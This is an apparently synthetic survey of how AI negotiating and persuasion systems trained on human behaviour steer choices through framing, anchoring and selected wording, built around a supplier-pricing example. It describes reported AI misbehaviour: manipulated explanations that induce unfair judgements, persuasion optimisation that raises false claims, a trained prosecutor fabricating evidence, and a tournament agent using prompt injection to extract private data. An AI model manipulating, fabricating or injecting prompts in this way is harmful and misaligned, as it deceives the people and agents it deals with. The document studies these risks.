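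### When framing stops paying

An optimizer has no incentive to reword a proposal if its acceptance model uses only the terms, but it may still have an incentive to anchor. If the model also receives earlier offers, it can learn that an offer of 88 is more likely to be accepted after an opening offer of 80, even without access to the text of the messages.

If framing has only a weak effect, the agent still gains from reframing its offer but may no longer gain from cutting the price. Suppose only 40% of suppliers start comparing offers with 90, while the rest still compare them with 100. The agent's best price is still 100, but 65% of suppliers accept it instead of 50%, and both companies are better off. If 70% start comparing offers with 90, the best price falls to about 96.

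A right to cancel also limits what a frame can do. In Salant and Siegel's model, the effect of a frame wears off after the purchase, and buyers then return anything they overpaid for. If returns are free, and the seller knows what buyers will pay and can choose the whole menu, framing adds nothing to profit. Framing becomes profitable again once returns cost the buyer something. A supplier that could cancel for free would drop the harmful contract at 88 when it remembered the other buyer's 90, but it would keep the contract at 94 and still lose the 6.

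A frame can be so strong that it hurts the seller. When buyers differ in how much they will pay, a strong frame may lead those who will pay less to choose a premium product that they later return, and the seller loses the sale of the basic one. A seller normally keeps the basic product poor so that buyers who will pay more won't choose it. If a milder frame makes the premium product more attractive to those buyers, the seller can improve the basic one without losing premium sales. Salant and Siegel find that this raises total welfare when few buyers have a low willingness to pay.

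People who deal with the same seller repeatedly may learn to expect the frame and stay away. But Ostrizek and Shishkin show in *Screening with Frames* that a seller can still use framing against a buyer who foresees the effect of each frame, by spreading the decision over three stages and changing the frame between them.

The manufacturer has a reason for restraint, because a supplier who later feels cheated may refuse to renew. With the comparison to 90, an offer of 94 earns the manufacturer 2.2 more per unit than an offer of 100. Suppose the next contract would be worth 8.8 per unit. If more than about 37% of the suppliers who signed at 94 later felt cheated and refused to renew, the agent would have done better to pay 100. This risk affects the agent's choice only if its reward includes future contracts, and an acceptance model trained on single decisions leaves them out.

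Hard bargaining also has immediate drawbacks. In simulations by Kwon and colleagues, the agent averaged 24.3 points in completed deals with its offer-selection method and 20.8 without it. But 16% of its negotiations failed with the method, compared with 4% without it, because the agent walked away when its partner would not concede. Across all negotiations, the method's advantage was only 1.1 points. For a time, the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues made low opening offers that led sellers to walk away, so it raised them. After it learned more persuasive messages, it lowered its opening offers again.

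A gain frame can also correct a mistake. Suppose the goods are worth only 96 to the manufacturer, so it can't afford to pay 100, and a mediator proposes 94. The supplier would get 4 more than its alternative of 90, and the manufacturer would be 2 better off. A supplier who compares the offer with its old price accepts only 8% of the time, because loss aversion makes a good deal look bad. If it compares the offer with 90 instead, it accepts 69% of the time. A system that maximizes acceptance would find this frame, but it would score the offer of 88 after an opening of 80 even higher, at 0.83.

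## Have systems trained on models of people steered their choices?

An optimizer gains from rewording an offer only if the new wording works on real people. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by training a model on people's past choices, searching for what steers the model, and trying the result on new people. The experiments differ in what the optimizer could change, and none involved a negotiated deal.

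### Changing only when rewards arrive

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to test whether mathematical models can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They called steering people with such models "choice engineering", after "choice architecture", Richard Thaler's term for nudging people without changing what their options are worth.

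In the competition, each person chose between two options 100 times. Each choice earned a small reward or nothing, and the person never learned what the other option would have earned. Contestants tried to make people choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible. Each option had to carry a reward in exactly 25 of the 100 rounds, so contestants could control only which rounds those were.

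To steer someone toward a target option, a choice architect might put all of that option's rewards at the start, to make a good first impression, and all the other option's rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated person who followed Q-learning, a standard model in which people estimate from experience what each option pays and usually pick the better one. The simulated person chose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimized for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a program that adapted to each choice raised it to 70%. A schedule optimized for a different model of choice, CATIE, reached only 53%, so optimizing for the wrong model of the chooser can work less well than following a rule of thumb.

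Real people are apparently closer to CATIE, a model that combines several habits, including a tendency to repeat earlier choices. In a competition with more than 3,000 participants, the winning schedule was based on CATIE and steered people's choices significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition, according to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025).

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used machine learning to build the model of people as well, training a neural network on the choices of 484 people in the same task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to assign the rewards. They trained the adversary against the first network because trial and error would have needed too many people. The adversary earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target, and it had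 to give each option exactly 25 rewards.

The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. Because the rewards were equal, people would be expected to choose it about 50% of the time without steering. The simulated person had chosen it 76% of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the steering effect carried over to real people.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. The adversary also learned that some people try the other option once, get nothing, and switch back. For them, it placed the other option's reward in the round right after that try.

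These tactics depended on data about people. The adversary trained on the human model got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target option only 55% of the time, and one trained on Q-learners got the human model to choose it only 58% of the time.

The two options gave rewards equally often overall, but many of the target's rewards came when people were already choosing it, so staying with it was not an obvious mistake. The buying agent could use a similar tactic as it moves from 91 to 94. If it raises its offer by 1 immediately after each concession from the supplier, conceding will seem to bring higher offers, although the final offer is the same as if the agent had opened at 94.

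A second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues changed only the order of what people saw. In each of 350 rounds, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. With the shapes in random order, they made 9.5 errors on average. When the adversary, trained on data from 770 people, arranged the same shapes, 139 new people averaged 11.7 errors. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people slip more often, but kept them spread out so that people would not become alert.

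The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person received 20 units and could hand some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner could return any share of it. The adversary, trained on data from 232 people, played the partner. In one version its goal was to earn as much as possible, and in the other it was to leave both players with equal totals.

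The greedy version repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair version played against 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random partner or the greedy one. If a person handed over 10 units, for example, the fair version would return about a third of the resulting 30, which gave each player 20. The game shows that the same model of people can be used to pursue a fair goal or an exploitative one, but it provides no evidence about the effects of presentation, because repayments are part of the terms.

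### Changing the explanation but not the advice

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) applied the method to people who make decisions with an AI adviser. Each participant judged 15 cases in one of four tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. The AI recommended an answer and explained it by showing how strongly each feature of the case had counted for or against that answer.

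Li and Yin trained a model to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then used gradient descent to adjust the explanation's numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the predicted chance of the decision they wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the sum of the numbers still had to favour it.

In the harmful version, the researchers pushed participants to treat groups unequally, for example by judging that men had high incomes and women did not, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend, and in false negatives. In the helpful version, they pushed participants towards the answer of a method that combines human and AI judgement and is usually more accurate than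 either alone. The comparison groups saw explanations from SHAP or LIME, two standard methods. Each task had 59 to 89 people per method.

| Task | People in the training data | Accuracy of the model of people | People given harmful explanations | Effect on fairness | People given helpful explanations | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | 82 | Wider gap in false positives | 77 | Higher |
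| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | 92 | Wider gap in false positives | 84 | Higher |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | 71 | Wider gap in false negatives | 69 | Higher |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | 65 | Wider gap in false positives, marginally significant | 46 | No significant change |

These are three clear harmful effects out of eight comparisons, which cover two measures of fairness on each of four tasks. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the effect was not uniform. The helpful explanations probably had little room to improve judgements of toxic text, because people with ordinary explanations already got more than 80% right. A fairly crude model was enough to steer people's decisions. It had learned from at most 80 people per task and mispredicted between a fifth and a third of their decisions.

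People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, whether the changes were harmful or helpful, so their ratings give no sign that they noticed anything unusual. But each person received only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. A supplier who reads only one description of the 94 also has nothing to compare it with.

The altered explanations gave people a false account of why the AI had made its recommendation, because the search that produced them started from random numbers and had no access to the AI's actual reasoning. In the price negotiation, this would be like keeping the offer at 94 and inventing the calculation behind it. The experiment shows that people can be steered even when the recommendation stays the same, but it is weaker evidence about framing that only changes the emphasis on true facts.

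### Choosing the words

Selecting among drafts has also been effective in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

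The team used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will change a person's view. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the model predicted would change the person's view most, as the buying agent does with its drafts. The position and general persuasion strategy stayed fixed, but the facts and wording could vary.

This selection added 2.32 percentage points, or about a third, to the 7.3-point average persuasive effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family. It added only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point average for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to select from. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

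Selection also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitation training raised it by 4.89 points. The false claims were probably a by-product of selection and not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts or better wording, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. However, 36–42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o without the reward model.

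Advertising comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because advertisers on Facebook often test several texts with the same image, title and audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used the results of such tests to train a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write texts that score well on the reward model.

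For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or a model that imitated good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1% for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. It is strong evidence that a system can learn from people's behaviour how to write text that changes what other people do.

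Better wording may not explain the whole increase. One text can mention a discount that another leaves out, so the two differ in information as well as presentation. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their text, which gave Facebook's system more chances to find one that worked. Clicking on an ad is also a weaker commitment than accepting an offer of 94, because the supplier who accepts has to deliver the goods and the person who clicks doesn't have to buy anything.

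A language model trained to sell to simulated people can also get better at selling to real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write competing sales pitches from descriptions of real products. Another language model simulated 20 different shoppers choosing between the pitches, and the first model was trained on the winners. The researchers then showed real people pitches from before and after training and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

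The product stayed the same, so the optimizer could change only what the model wrote about it. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, far too little to explain the preference. Most of the advantage must have come from changes that El and Zou's check for misrepresentation did not flag, such as a better choice of facts or more attractive wording. Training can also make a seller less truthful while hardly making it more persuasive. One form of training barely improved a second model's results with the simulated shoppers but raised its misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43%.

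### Training on people's reactions

Concern about training language models on human feedback grew in 2024, with studies by Williams and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites both among the evidence that such training can lead to manipulation or wider dishonesty.

Meta later tried something similar on real users of its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then trained new versions with a reward that combined predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

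A small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot kept ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the system had learned to prompt hearts without giving better answers.

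Wei and colleagues simulated a task with higher stakes. One language model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another played a juror. The evidence in each case was fixed, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards a conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after. Some of these were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies, because training also made the model worse at recognizing its own fabrications.

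Misrepresentation and pressuring the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most closely linked to success. Logical argument and anchoring were also linked to it. Wei and colleagues count anchoring as an acceptable tactic, so a prosecutor that learned to rely on anchors would not look misaligned by their measure. But the juror was a language model, and its reaction to an anchor is weak evidence of how a human juror would react.

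### The untested link

The table compares the experiments that tested an optimized system on people, and adds the Habermas Machine.

| Experiment | What stayed fixed | What the optimizer could change | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice task | Number of rewards for each option | Timing of the rewards | Which option to pick, for one cent per reward |
| Li and Yin | The case and the AI's recommendation | The explanation | A judgement about a person or a text |
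| Hackenburg and colleagues | The position and the strategy | Facts and wording of each reply | How far they agreed with the position |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image, title and audience in the training comparisons | Text of the advertisement | Whether to click |
| Han and colleagues | Weights on helpfulness and safety | The whole reply | Whether to leave a heart |
| El and Zou | The product | The sales pitch | Which pitch made them more likely to buy |
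| Habermas Machine | The question and the members' opinions | Positions and wording of the statement | Which statement to endorse |

The Habermas Machine is the closest to a proposal generator that learns from human acceptance, but it chose positions and wording together.

No published experiment appears to have trained a proposal generator on people's decisions to accept or refuse deals, let it choose the wording while the terms stayed fixed, and measured whether new people accepted more often. The argument's untested claim is therefore that optimized wording can get people to accept a deal with real consequences that they would otherwise refuse.

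Two papers from 2026 come close to testing whether systems trained on models of people can steer their choices. The bargaining agent in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) uses a fitted acceptance model to decide what share to propose. The model's inputs include the share, the number of earlier refusals and the other side's last proposal, but not the proposal's wording. The seller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) learned to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 issues and could write its own messages, but its buyers were language models.

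*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also changed a negotiator's offers. As a buyer, it learned to open far below its target price. It had learned its persuasive phrases mainly by imitating examples at an earlier stage, and reinforcement learning taught it when to commit to them. This fits the argument that an optimizer can favour a tactic already present in its drafts without anyone telling it to.

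Another experiment used real shoppers, but its chatbot was not trained on their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles. More than half picked a sponsored book, even when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, they kept it about as often as shoppers whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. This shows that people will stand by a choice that an AI has steered, at least when small sums are involved. However, the chatbot steered them between different books, not between two descriptions of the same book.

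On this evidence, optimized wording would probably affect acceptance, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. People risk little when they give a click, a heart or an opinion, while a supplier has money at stake, time to think and a firm bid of 90 from another buyer. But the face-to-face bargaining experiments on offers and requests showed that wording can affect people's concessions even when those concessions affect their own pay, and nobody had optimized that wording.

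The buying agent could provide a direct test. Its developers would train an acceptance model on suppliers' past decisions, then fix the offer at 94 and keep all other terms the same. The agent would write 32 truthful drafts for each new supplier and send either a random draft or the one with the highest predicted acceptance. If half the suppliers accept a random draft, the test would need about 1,600 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 55%. Detecting an increase to 70% would take just over 90 in each group.

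A further test would let the agent choose the price too. One version of the agent would have to use a standard message, and the other could write its own. If the second version chose lower prices and just as many suppliers accepted, it would have used presentation in place of better terms. So far, the evidence for this substitution comes from economic models and from negotiations between language models.

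## What do language models that negotiate do today, and do people notice?

Companies already use software to bargain with their suppliers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart adopted a platform from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled one by one. Suppliers can use agents too, and most of the experiments below set one language model against another. The results apply directly when both sides use agents, but are a weaker guide to what happens when a model negotiates with a person.

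### Warm agents and dominant agents

Vaccaro and colleagues held a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other in exercises about a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Price was the only issue in the chair sale, while the lease and job offer let both sides gain by trading one issue against another. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Vaccaro has since analysed more than 180,000, according to the French technology site Clubic.

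The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (roughly, assertiveness). Warm agents reached deals more often, whether or not price was the only issue. Their counterparts, which were also language models, rated them better on a questionnaire about the negotiation. In the exercises with several issues, warm agents also earned more points on average, but only because they had fewer impasses. In completed deals they earned fewer points than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more value.

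This does not show that warm wording wins deals when the terms stay the same. The people who wrote the instructions chose how warm to make them, and instructions that make an agent friendly may also make it concede more, which would explain both the extra deals and the lower earnings from each one. To separate the effect of tone from that of concessions, researchers would need agents that make identical offers in different tones.

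Some tactics in the tournament had no human equivalent. One of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make the opposing model reveal private information. A human supplier would have no reason to obey such an instruction. According to Clubic, Vaccaro concluded that what works against an AI agent is different from what works against a person.

In the tournament's human section, 259 people also took part in 1,550 negotiations against the agents. Their satisfaction ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.54, so the two share about 29% of their variation. An agent that has learned to please models will therefore probably please people to some extent. But the questionnaire measured how people felt afterwards, which is a poor guide to which offers they would have refused.

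### Anchors between models

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested anchoring by having two copies of the same model bargain over 161 products from Craigslist listings. The buyer and seller each had a target price. In the first version, neither had instructions about anchors. In the second, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In the third, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this.

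The table shows how much the final price rose compared with the first version, as a percentage of the gap between the seller's and buyer's targets. For example, if the seller's target were 100 and the buyer's 90, a rise of 26% would add 2.6 to the price.

| Model playing both sides | Rise when the seller opened high | Rise when the buyer also had a warning | Share of the effect that the warning removed |
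|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 15% | 49% |

The warning helped all four buyers, but they still paid more than they would have without the anchor. Takenami and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1, buying from a GPT-4o seller, lost as much to an anchor as GPT-4o did, but with a warning it lost only half as much. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 even without a warning, and lost nothing with one.

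Anchoring may not explain the whole rise in price, because an instruction to open high may also make a seller tougher for the rest of the negotiation. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300, which is more than a $200 higher opening would normally add on its own.

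Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, avoided part of this problem by setting the opening price themselves. They had three of Google's older Gemini models buy a camera from a seller that opened at either $520 or $550. The higher opening raised the average final price by $12.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, or between 18 and 49 cents for each extra dollar in the opening price. De Haan and Linde found the equivalent of about 22 cents for people who saw a random number, but a seller's opening offer, unlike a random number, also gives the buyer information.

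Models with better general reasoning still showed the pattern at the end of 2025. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain against copies of themselves in 100 games with varying costs and values. The correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Petrowsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for people.

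These correlations probably overstate the effect of the opening offer. Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers whose costs ranged from 20 to 40 often opened at the same round number, such as 50. A model that tends to favor a particular price may both open and close near it, without the opening offer influencing the final price. The correlations may also not hold for the much stronger models that developers have released since.

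### Training against a simulated supplier

When a language model stands in for the person who accepts or refuses a proposal, as in ASTRA, a generator trained against it learns which proposals the model accepts. The generator therefore learns to exploit any biases that only the model has and to ignore any human reactions that the model doesn't reproduce.

Language models and people seem to differ in how satisfied they are after an ambitious opening offer. Takenami and colleagues found that in 32 of 50 pairs of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o, the buyer was more satisfied after the seller's high opening, although the agreed price was higher. They suggest that the buyer treated the drop from a high opening as a success. The average differences were small, and satisfaction with the process rose only from 5.30 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. But in the human studies that Petrowsky and colleagues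 combined, people who received ambitious offers were clearly less satisfied and reached fewer deals.

Suppose the buying agent's developers train it against a simulated supplier that never walks out in anger and whose agreed price moves by 0.49 for each unit change in the opening offer, as Gemini 1.0 Pro's did. Opening at 85 instead of 94 would cut the average price from 97 to about 92.6, and 90 of 100 suppliers would still settle. The manufacturer's average gain per negotiation would rise from 11.7 to about 15.7. In the earlier illustration with human suppliers, the same change lost nine deals and raised the average gain by only 1.3. The simulation would make the low opening look about three times as valuable as it is, and training would not teach the agent to avoid insulting people.

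With a simulated supplier that reacted like Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimated benefit would be about 1.5, much closer to the human figure. The developers could not know in advance which model gives the better estimate. Ríos and colleagues found that models also differ in how they divide the gains. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the seller did better if the range of possible agreement was narrow, and the buyer did better once it widened to about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a range of 58, an agent trained against Gemini would therefore learn that sellers usually come out ahead, while one trained against Claude would learn that buyers do.

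Small models also make moves that people rarely make. In one of the negotiations that Oh and colleagues examined, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480. An opponent trained against such a buyer might learn to hold its price and wait for the offer to rise again. That strategy would work poorly against people, who seldom withdraw a concession and then restore it.

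Some of the models' biases match people's. Takenami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Suri and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 showed similar framing and endowment effects. A frame that a generator discovers with a simulated supplier might therefore work on a real one, just as El and Zou's sales pitches worked on human shoppers after simulated ones. Training in simulation can teach a generator some manipulation that works on people, along with tactics that only work on models.

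The score that developers use to train an agent can also favour presentation. Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between models and asked which negotiation in each pair was better. Profit alone predicted their choices fairly poorly, at 0.68 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A broader score called MERIT reached 0.80. It gives roughly equal weight to the buyer's gain, how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted, and how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's opening price.

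The last of these depends on the opening number as well as on the terms. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400 and sells for $450. The buyer scores 0.58 on this part of the measure if the seller opened at $520 and 0.67 if the seller opened at $550, although the buyer pays the same price for the same camera. A mediating system that judged its deals this way could raise the score by showing buyers a higher price first. Much of the improvement in predictions may come from the match between the purchase and what the buyer wanted, so it doesn't prove that people care about the drop from the opening price.

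### Agents that traded for real people

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees in San Francisco (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each employee told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in an internal chat channel, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

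Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

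The stronger model's advantage may have come partly from its opening prices. In one market, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. But the competition between bidders also helped the Opus agent, and a stronger model may also choose better partners, judge better when to hold out and write better messages. Anthropic changed the whole model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from presentation.

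Participants' instructions made less difference. Sellers who told Claude to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra did find that people's instructions affect how well their agents do.

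After the trading, participants saw the results of all four markets without knowing which was real or what made them different. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

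The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku seller who got too little and a Haiku buyer who paid too much would have moved the average in opposite directions, so it could be near 4 even if both thought their deals were unfair. People's satisfaction with their own deals avoids this problem. It was only 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant.

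Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. This split is consistent with chance, but also with a real preference. Even if 70% of people preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. The safest reading is that people did not reliably notice the difference, even with both results in front of them.

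Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, reports on employees in six offices who each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agent predicted their preferences. The agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

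Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. According to Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book. The agents with the added goal accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but ruthlessness added only 0.02 points to the study's score, compared with 0.12 for using Opus instead of Haiku.

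That score depended on Claude's ranking of the books, not the person's own, so an agent could score well and still bring home a book its owner did not want. Similarly, a stronger agent that does not know how much a supplier values prompt payment may win a higher price when accepting a lower price for faster payment would have helped the supplier more.

### When a person works with the model directly

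The Anthropic employees judged deals their agents had already made, but in another Anthropic experiment people made the decisions themselves while a model argued for one side. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report on the study, describes how 50 data analysts used Claude to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme. Each analyst made four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which method Claude would favour, and the researchers forbade Claude to mislead the analyst.

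The analysts chose Claude's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When an analyst had already stated a view and Claude disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. When explaining their choices later, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from Claude.

This is strong evidence that a model can steer experts without false statements, but weaker evidence that the experts failed to notice, since people explaining a choice may give their reasons without saying where they got them. The researchers deliberately made Claude's preferences stronger than usual, and the analysts lost nothing by following them because both methods were defensible. Analysts who worked with the AI also finished faster and made fewer serious errors, so they had some reason to trust it.

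Claude could give the analysts new arguments as well as a different emphasis, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of presentation. A supplier would probably also be warier of the buyer's agent than the analysts were of their assistant, but might not be warier of a neutral mediating system.

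## How can exploitation be told apart from fair presentation?

Any description of an offer frames it in some way, so fair presentation can't require the buying agent to avoid framing. But a reviewer can still find out whether the supplier's answer depends on the frame, and economists have worked out what an observer may infer about people's preferences in each case.

### Choices that survive a change of frame

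Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of names on a ballot. In their notation A is the set of options, f is the frame, and c(A, f) is the option the person picks. They rank x above y only if the person picks x over y in every frame:

x ≻ y if c({x, y}, f) = x for every frame f

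*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) independently developed a similar theory. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y, in any frame, from any set of options that includes x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles, so an adviser who follows it can't lead someone through a series of improvements back to where they started.

Suppose a supplier accepts any offer that is not a loss by the comparison in the message. It would accept 100 or more and refuse anything below 90, whether the message mentions its current price or its other buyer. Between 90 and 100 its answer depends on the message, so the theory doesn't rank accepting above refusing, or the reverse. Bernheim and Rangel advise living with this ambiguity. If the supplier signs at 94 but would have refused under the other comparison, neither response shows whether it prefers the deal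 to holding out.

A new frame can widen the ambiguous range. If the agent opens at 80 and the supplier compares later offers with that, the supplier will also accept 88, and the theory no longer ranks refusing 88 above accepting it. A buyer could therefore make almost any bad deal ambiguous by finding one presentation under which people accept it.

Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding choices that people made while misperceiving their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they prefer to be hit by a car. A simple test of knowledge can be enough to disqualify a choice. It would disqualify the choice of a supplier who signed at 88 because it had forgotten the other buyer's 90, but not that of a supplier who remembered the 90 and signed anyway. Bernheim and Rangel also mention excluding situations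 that manipulate the chooser, but a reviewer who wants to detect manipulation can't begin by assuming which situations those are.

Asking the supplier which description should count doesn't help much either, because the answer is another choice that may depend on how the reviewer words the question. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a further choice between the different answers would raise the same problem, with no natural place to stop.

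Even when someone makes the same choice under every frame, that choice is limited evidence of what is good for them. Salant and Rubinstein consider it a strong assumption to equate choice with well-being. In one of their examples, a person considers only the options they notice first. The ranking inferred from the person's choices then puts x above y only if they both prefer x and notice it sooner, so it reflects attention as well as preference.

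### What a reviewer can infer from one answer each

A supplier normally sees one message and gives one answer, so nobody observes whether it would have given a different answer to the other description. Showing it both descriptions in turn is an imperfect solution, because the order in which people see them can affect their choices. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what a reviewer can learn from groups rather than individuals.

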